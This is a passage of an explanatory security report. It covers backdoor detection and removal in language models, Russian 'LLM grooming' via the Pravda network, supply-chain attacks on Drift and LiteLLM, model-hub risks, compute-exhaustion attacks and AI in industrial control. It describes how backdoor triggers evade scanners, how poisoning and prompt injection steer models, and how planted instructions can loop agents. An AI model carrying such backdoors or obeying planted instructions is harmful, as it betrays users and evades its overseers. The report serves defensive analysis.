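In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 per cent. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code. A model also might not leak a trigger that is something other than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related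 to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search that defenders could use if they knew which behaviour to look for. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, though the test was easier than a real search because they had put the trigger on the list. But 97 per cent of random tokens made one model label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first in that model was not evidence that a token was the trigger. No list of tokens would find their backdoor that made models hostile to one public figure whenever he came up, because it had no trigger phrase.

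A trigger may also leave traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models and recovered part of the trigger in every case without running the model. Attackers who knew the recovery rule could train a model to defeat it, although the traces did not disappear.

### Removing or containing it

Developers who find a trigger still have to remove the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting half of each model's attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. This cut the success of backdoors that stop models refusing requests from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The method did not work on backdoors that turned a model's tone negative. Deleting 90 per cent of the heads made those backdoors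 more effective, and the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

More selective methods look better so far. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers found internal signals that distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off a signal that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, but switching off other signals that carry the information onward could suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger, but a defender usually would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a form of adversarial training on a model's internal signals that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

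Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict the agent's actions or require a person's approval, as with prompt injection, because this can work whatever the trigger is. They did not test payloads that vary with the situation. A coding agent with such a backdoor might write a subtle flaw into a company's software, which would look like any other change awaiting approval.

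## Propaganda aimed at chatbots: the Pravda network

Propagandists who poison a model want to change its answers to ordinary questions from ordinary people, so they have no use for a secret trigger. Since early 2025, several research groups have argued that the Pravda network, a large set of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin stories, is an attempt to do this. Some chatbots have cited these sites, but it is much less clear how far the network has changed chatbots' answers. Audits have found that chatbots repeat Russian claims in anywhere from 5 to about 70 per cent of answers.

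### The sites and their readers

VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, described the network's first five sites in February 2024. A year later, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US disinformation research group, listed 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains. Each site targets a country, a language, an organisation such as NATO or a leader such as Emmanuel Macron. The sites publish only machine-translated copies of articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

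To estimate the network's output, the researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours. The mean was 213 per site, which implies more than 3.6 million articles a year across the network. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site published over half the articles in the sample. It may well be too low, since the sample did not include a site about the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

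DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) traces the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea whose owner has links to the Russian-backed authorities there. DFRLab is a research laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Its evidence connects the network to people working under Russian occupation but does not show that they acted on orders from Moscow.

Few people seem to read the sites. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that two of them had 955 and 1,006 monthly visitors. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It concluded that they were most likely intended for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and training sets. It called the technique "LLM grooming", the deliberate placement of content so that large language models will absorb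 and repeat it.

The evidence that the network was meant to influence chatbots is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project points out that the network began in February 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report dates its founding to early 2022, before that release. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. His remark doesn't show that the people who built the Pravda sites had the same idea.

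Other motives are also plausible. The American Sunlight Project lists two: saturating the web so that other sites pick up the stories, and making claims more believable by showing them to people in several places. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions a third, that the network exists mainly to impress Western observers with Russia's influence. A cheap automated network could serve all of these purposes at once.

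### Training data and live search

A false story can enter a chatbot's answer through training data or a live web search. If a developer trains a model on the story, the model may repeat it long after the page has disappeared. The chatbot may also find the story in a search and add it to the model's input, much as Copilot does with emails. Both are data poisoning if someone planted the story to get it into chatbots' answers.

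Researchers need different evidence to show that a chatbot found Pravda pages through search than to show that its model trained on them. If an answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot's search found that page, but the model may never have trained on it. To study training, researchers have to look for the pages in the training data, or switch search off and test what the model has memorised.

The remedies also differ, since a company can immediately exclude a domain from its chatbot's searches but has to filter training data before it trains the model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a full retrain as the only way to remove harmful content afterwards. That may be too pessimistic for a mild slant, since Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of a planted preference for a brand.

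Excluding the Pravda domains also does not keep chatbots from picking up claims that have spread elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports Pravda links among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections users add to posts on X. A chatbot could pick up a claim from either without visiting a Pravda site.

### Two audits from 2025

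The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the story in 48.2 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent.

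Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". That is how many articles the network published, and a test of 15 stories cannot show that chatbots absorbed all of them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) referred to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

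They attribute the links to *data voids*, topics on which reliable information is scarce, so that a search mostly finds poor sources. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the 34 references. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, on subjects such as biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced the other 20. The three questions about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked produced none. The researchers argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

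This is good evidence that Pravda pages surface where they have little competition, but weaker evidence about intent, because someone trying to groom chatbots would also succeed first on topics nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything takes almost no effort and also fills the voids.

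Data voids cannot explain the whole gap between 33 and 5 per cent either, because ten of the 13 questions in the study with the lower figure were also narrow. The two teams tested different sets of chatbots and may have judged answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders cannot work out how much each difference mattered.

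Counting Pravda links is also a poor way to measure how often chatbots support false claims. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. A false answer without a Pravda link may come from another website or from training, or it may be a hallucination.

### Audits of newer chatbots

Audits published in late 2026 still reach different results, and the choice of questions explains much more of the difference. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the research group Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions built from known data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Only Russian state-aligned sites reported this, and GDI says it had not happened. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested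 claims. Claude repeated the claim it was asked about in 70 per cent of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71 per cent.

The "repeated" category includes answers that did not present the claim as true, such as Claude's answer about Volnoye, which attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28 per cent. Of all 128 answers, that is about 34 per cent for Mistral and 20 per cent for Claude. Asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence of the capture and sometimes stated it as fact.

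*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower on ordinary questions. An early version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, appeared in May, so the models may be older than the ones GDI tested.

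Both results could be true of the same chatbot. Suppose it states a false claim as fact in 30 per cent of answers on data voids and in 2 per cent of other answers. The overall rate would be 16 per cent in an audit where half the questions concern data voids, and 3.4 per cent in one where a twentieth do. To estimate how often users see false claims, researchers would need to know what users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on this. The wording of questions also matters. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources more often when the question was biased in Russia's favour.

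A chatbot can face a data void even when good reporting exists. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

The language of the question may matter even more. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 per cent of the Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of the English ones and 4.0 per cent of the Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of these sources, and most of the rest were of openly Russian state media and institutions.

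These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot be the main cause there. They also did not become more common as the election approached. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistants' ordinary methods of choosing sources were responsible, rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely disclosed to voters that a source was linked to a state.

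GDI also tested the obvious remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included one of those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the claims clearly reached Claude by other routes. Demos, a British think tank, warns of one such route, placing false stories on sites that look reputable. Its study of 3,000 answers from five models, reported by InternetUA, found that about one in six backed claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, while 52 per cent refuted them.

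### What models have learned from state media

DFRLab looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network. A year later it held about 40,000 pages in English. The network makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers to visit, although ordinary websites do this too.

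DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The comparison is weak, because a Pravda article about the war in Ukraine has no rare trigger and competes with a vast amount of other writing about the war. Forty thousand pages are also only 0.002 per cent of a monthly crawl of about two billion pages. Pravda's share could be much higher on obscure topics, so any effect would probably appear there first.

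Nobody has yet shown that a major model memorised Pravda articles. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether it would continue them word for word, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model did reproduce almost exactly a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

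The model did not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, could not have affected the model, because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that load their text and so saved the pages without it. But Glassbridge sites also carry press releases that load without scripts, and the model reproduced one almost word for word. In it, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted its documentary about the Iraq War.

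The best evidence that propaganda can influence a model through training concerns China's domestic media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, and found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. The share was between 3 and 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

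They then further trained a small open-weight model on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. This shows that such articles can shift a model's answers. It doesn't show how many it would take if they were scattered through a full training set, because this model was trained on them all together at the end and its earlier training had included little Chinese.

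Waight and colleagues do not think China intended this. Its government floods the domestic press with its own articles and censors critics to influence its citizens, and models learn from what remains. The researchers worry that states will now try to influence models deliberately. The Pravda network may be an early attempt, but it has far less material than the Chinese government and, at least in English, far more competition from other sources.

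### Effects on people

None of these audits measured whether anyone changed their mind. Alyukov and colleagues think users will rarely see the false claims, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

Breaking news is an exception, because millions of people may ask about a story before any reliable account exists. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation the next morning. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

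Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis, argues that such a claim gains authority when a chatbot gives it as an answer. That is plausible, but the video had more than 850,000 views on its first day, and there is no comparable figure for how many people encountered the accusation through a chatbot. She adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots at all.

### Cyber operation or influence operation?

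Alyukov and colleagues classify LLM grooming as a form of data poisoning, which would make it an attack on an AI system. EU DisinfoLab, a European research organisation, discusses it as foreign information manipulation and interference. The two descriptions are compatible. The Pravda network's operators publish pages on their own sites and let crawlers copy them, so they do not need to break into anything. If they intend to change chatbots' answers, they are running an influence operation that exploits a weakness in AI systems.

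The label affects who is expected to act and how they measure success. Security engineers would treat the false answers as a product flaw, filter the training data and test whether the answers improve, none of which requires knowing anyone's motive. An agency that counters foreign influence would also want to know who ordered the operation and whether it persuaded anybody, but the evidence about Pravda is limited on both points.

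Calling the network a cyberattack could also lead governments to overreact. Alyukov and colleagues warn that alarm about disinformation can increase support for repressive policies, and that the people running Russian campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. They would prefer that search engines warn users and the chatbots that rely on search results when a topic has few reliable sources, and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. That would help with Volnoye, but it would not help the Russian-speaking voters in Latvia, whose assistants cited state media on topics that other outlets had covered well.

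## Attacks through shared AI suppliers and software

Thieves who want a company's private data can start by breaking into one of its suppliers. Thieves broke into the supplier of Drift, an AI chat service, and in August 2025 they copied records from hundreds of the companies that used it. In 2026, attackers twice hid malware in LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to language models.

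### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies use Drift to chat with website visitors, and many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. An employee approves the connection once, and Salesforce gives Drift a *token*, a string of characters that Drift sends with each request. Salesforce checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but not who sent it. Anyone who copies the token can make the same requests, without a password or a second login check, until it expires or someone revokes it.

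The break-in began months earlier at Salesloft, the company that owns Drift. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud and obtained the tokens of Drift's customers.

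From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used these tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. They used a program to automate the theft for each company, according to Google analyst Austin Larsen, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. On 9 August, they also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's separate email connection, according to the cloud security company Wiz.

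On 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but the alert did not mention that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace, while Google revoked the stolen email tokens and disabled Drift's email connection. By 28 August, it was clear that services other than Salesforce were also affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. SecurityWeek reports that the link between Salesforce and Salesloft was restored on 7 September.

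Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected, and Cyber Daily names Cloudflare and Zscaler among the victims. The number of thefts is probably much closer to 700 than to 22, because many companies had little reason to announce a theft and CyberScoop also reports that the group stole data from hundreds of organisations.

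The way Drift stored its customers' access was a weakness, because an intruder who reached one company's servers could take the tokens of many others. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, and Google said it did not involve a flaw in Salesforce. Both statements may be right if they refer only to bugs in the two products.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets programmers use models from many companies without writing separate code for each. Some companies run it as a gateway that handles all their requests to AI models, so it stores the keys to their accounts with the model providers. Programmers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public software repository. LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

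The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws. The Hacker News (2026) connects both attacks to a group called TeamPCP. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had not replaced all its credentials after an earlier intrusion, so the attackers still had access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a related component to malicious code. A programmer who requested an old, trusted version of that component by its label could get the malicious code instead.

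LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its automated process for testing and releasing software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, list three mistakes in *Security Townhall Updates*. They had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, every step of the process shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were permanently available there. The compromised scanner could therefore read the token for publishing on PyPI.

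The attackers used it on 24 March to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.7 had the malware in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and the keys to AI models, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

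FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. A plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, depended on LiteLLM and had installed it. Because of a bug, the malware started a new Python process that triggered the malware again, and this repeated until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

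### Time exposed, downloads and victims

Accounts of the March attack differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

PyPI's figure seems the most reliable because its staff carried out the quarantine. They received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed. The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI's count averages about 780 downloads a minute, and Hnyk's about 1,020.

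The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims because automated systems that build and test software may download the same package many times a day. One company can account for thousands of downloads. Stolen files give a better idea of who was exposed. The security company Hudson Rock (2026) obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 captures from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains.

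The Hacker News warns that similar totals from CloudSEK, another security company, measure potential exposure and do not show that anyone used the stolen credentials. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) attributes an estimate of 434,000 exposed build pipelines to CloudSEK, but CloudSEK's number counts captured files and transfers of stolen data. The list of organisations could also be too short. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, notes that many captures contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so nobody can warn the people affected.

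The main confirmed victim of the LiteLLM malware is Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. When Fortune covered the breach, reports that the thieves had obtained AI companies' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. If those reports are right, the attackers learned about leading companies' training methods without entering those companies' networks.

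The Trivy attack had other victims. The security company Checkmarx said credentials stolen through Trivy gave attackers access to its code. The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that the same attack led to the theft of about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the theft.

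### LiteLLM's official release becomes the malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run packages of its software) so that users could check where the images came from. In October, a different attack made the official release process produce malware. GitGuardian noted in November that no source had linked the two attacks.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account. The agents needed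 a token to propose code changes, but this one gave them far more access than that required.

The attacker used the owner's token to steal the tokens of two engineers, then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious source. That change required approval, which the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules requiring it. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another. LiteLLM normally required release approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule that week to publish releases more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, and think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to make the activity look less suspicious.

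LiteLLM's systems published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI stopped distributing it by 13:23, but removing the Docker images took until 14:20. In March, users of the official Docker image had been safe. This time, the image's signature did not protect them, because it showed only that the image came from LiteLLM's release process, which the attacker controlled.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware again ran whenever Python started. GitGuardian adds that the malware searched the gateway's database, where companies keep their keys to AI providers. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to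 see which AI models the credentials could run. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense, which Wiz calls "LLMjacking". No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

| Incident | How the attackers reached users | Time exposed | Reported scale | Publicly confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Tokens taken from Drift's servers | 8 to 18 August | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | 22 companies by September 2025 |
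| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen PyPI token | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | Over 119,000 downloads | Mercor |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Control of the official release process | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads | None by 26 October 2026 |

In all three incidents, the attackers exploited ordinary software and stolen credentials and did not have to mislead a model. The same methods work against companies that use no AI. AI mainly affected what the attackers could steal, such as the keys to a company's models, and sometimes how the malware arrived, as with the plugin in Cursor.

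Another attack, in August 2025, came closer to exploiting AI. Attackers hid malware in Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. They still got in through an ordinary software package, but the malware then instructed AI coding tools already installed on developers' computers to look for secrets.

### Waiting before an update

PyPI recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that makes a computer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day delay would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, since each malicious version disappeared from PyPI within three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless a separate tool lets those through, and it works only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, an early warning came from a computer that crashed after installing the new version. If everyone waited, discovery would depend more on the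 researchers who scan new packages.

Programmers can also *pin* a package, which means naming the exact version to install, and record its cryptographic hash so that nobody can replace the file unnoticed. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations in March simply took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A company that had never chosen LiteLLM could therefore be exposed through another package that depended on it.

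Another option is to use fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the package.

PyPI recommends that publishers use short-lived credentials. With these, the compromised scanner would have had no permanent publishing token to steal in March, but they would not have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the process that used them. Revoking the leaked master key in May would have blocked that attacker's way in, and would have been much simpler than rebuilding the release process.

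### Model hubs and model files

A *model hub* is a website where people publish models and datasets for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face. As on PyPI, an attacker can publish under a misleading name or take over a trusted publisher's account. Model files add two more risks.

Model files saved in pickle, a common older Python format, can include instructions that the computer carries out while loading them. Someone trying out a model may therefore start a hidden program before asking the model anything. Newer formats such as safetensors remove this risk by storing the weights as plain numbers. However, some models also come with separate program files, which can be just as dangerous to load.

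A model file that contains only numbers can still have a backdoor. A malware scanner would not detect it, because the file contains no malicious program. Checking the file's hash does not help either if the publisher added the backdoor. A hub could run a backdoor scanner like Microsoft's on the models it hosts, though the scanner would miss some backdoors.

The harm to users from an intrusion at the hub itself, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, depends on what the intruder can reach. Someone who can only read files could copy private models and datasets. If the hub also stores tokens for other services, the intruder could use those as the Drift thieves did. An intruder who can change files could do more damage by replacing a popular model, because every company whose software automatically downloads the latest version would receive the replacement. A hospital that had recorded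 the hash of the version it tested would notice the change, and one that kept its own copy would not receive the replacement.

### Using up a model's computing power

Attackers can also try to stop an AI service from working. The oldest method is flooding, in which many computers send so many requests that the service cannot answer its real users. This works against any website and does not exploit the AI.

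An attacker who understands language models can overload a service with far fewer requests. A model runs once for each token it writes, so a short question that produces a very long answer takes much more computation than an ordinary one. Suppose a service can write 500,000 tokens a minute, enough for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens. An attacker can use all of that capacity with ten questions a minute if each produces 50,000 tokens. A limit on the number of requests would be unlikely to stop ten more, so the service has to limit the tokens or computing time each user can consume. That would also interrupt some people with good reason to request long answers.

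Agents make this easier because one request can lead to many steps. A web page with planted instructions could send an agent back and forth between two tools until it reaches a limit. The attacker would not need an account, and the agent's owner would pay for the work.

Such an attack could go unnoticed if the service kept working, as an accident at LiteLLM in July 2026 shows. A change to the software stopped some customers from reusing earlier computation when they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through Amazon's cloud. LiteLLM reports that their daily spending doubled or tripled for the same amount of use, but every answer was still correct. The only signs were the higher bill and a fall in the share of computation reused, from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent.

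Another accident, in September, stopped one customer's gateway. A model provider kept failing, and each time the gateway retried, a bug roughly doubled the size of its record of failed attempts. A database that the gateway used was also unreachable at the time, which caused the software to write out the whole record with every request. One process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's servers failed in two waves over three days. The gateway made it easy to switch between AI providers, but the customer could not reach any of them through it while it was down.

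### When several AI services fail together

AI companies also share suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time. The outage began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30, and Cloudflare had fixed everything by 17:06.

A change to one of Cloudflare's own databases doubled the size of a file used by the model that tells human visitors from automated ones. The program that handled web traffic had a fixed limit on the size of that file and failed when the file exceeded it. The failure was in the ordinary software around the model, and the model itself had made no mistake. Cloudflare's engineers had at first suspected a flood of malicious traffic.

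An outage like this is a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. Correlated failures can make a backup system much less useful. Suppose a hospital pays for two AI assistants from different companies, each of which is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each assistant's downtime comes from a supplier they share, both are down about 0.5 per cent of the time, or nearly two days a year. To judge this risk, the hospital would have to find out which suppliers the two companies share, and the companies may be unwilling to say.

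## AI in power, water and industrial control

Power grids, waterworks and factories run on *operational technology* (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical processes. Most of the AI in these plants forecasts, warns or advises, and people or ordinary control equipment act on its output. In simulations, attackers who altered the data this AI relies on pushed voltages out of their permitted range and caused blackout recoveries to fail. There appears to be no publicly confirmed attack of this kind on a real plant.

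### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue Model, a stack of levels. Sensors, pumps and valves are at the bottom, and the small computers that control them, called programmable logic controllers (PLCs), are just above. Control-room systems come next, and the company's business network is at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies from six other countries, uses these levels to show where AI is found. Models that make predictions from measurements typically work at the lower levels, while language models typically work on the business network, sometimes with data copied from the plant.

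Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when a measurement such as pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever an AI model has recommended.

| Role of the AI | What a wrong output can do | What usually prevents physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Operators schedule too little or too much power | Reserve capacity, live measurements |
| Predicting faults | Staff replace a sound part or miss a failing one | Inspections, alarms, automatic shutdown |
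| Detecting anomalies | An attack goes unnoticed, or false alarms distract staff | Other alarms, fixed limits |
| Advising operators | An operator takes a harmful step or delays a necessary one | The operator's judgement, fixed limits |
| Setting controls | Equipment receives a harmful setting directly | Fixed limits, the safety system, operators who notice in time |

Fixed limits are less useful against slow damage, which may never push any single measurement past its limit. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to attack water-treatment equipment by gradually wearing it out and lowering product quality. The attack blended into normal operation and evaded AI-based detection.

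An operator can also receive bad advice based on inputs that look normal. Some plants use a *digital twin*, a model that estimates conditions the sensors can't measure directly. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested twins of a nuclear cooling system that take 102 inputs. Altering very few of them, within physically plausible ranges, produced an error of 34.2 per cent and moved the predicted hot spot. Language models that write technical documents can also give bad advice. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1 per cent of 3,000 prompt injections succeeded against five models converting industrial information into structured documents. An engineer who relied on a corrupted document could set up equipment incorrectly.

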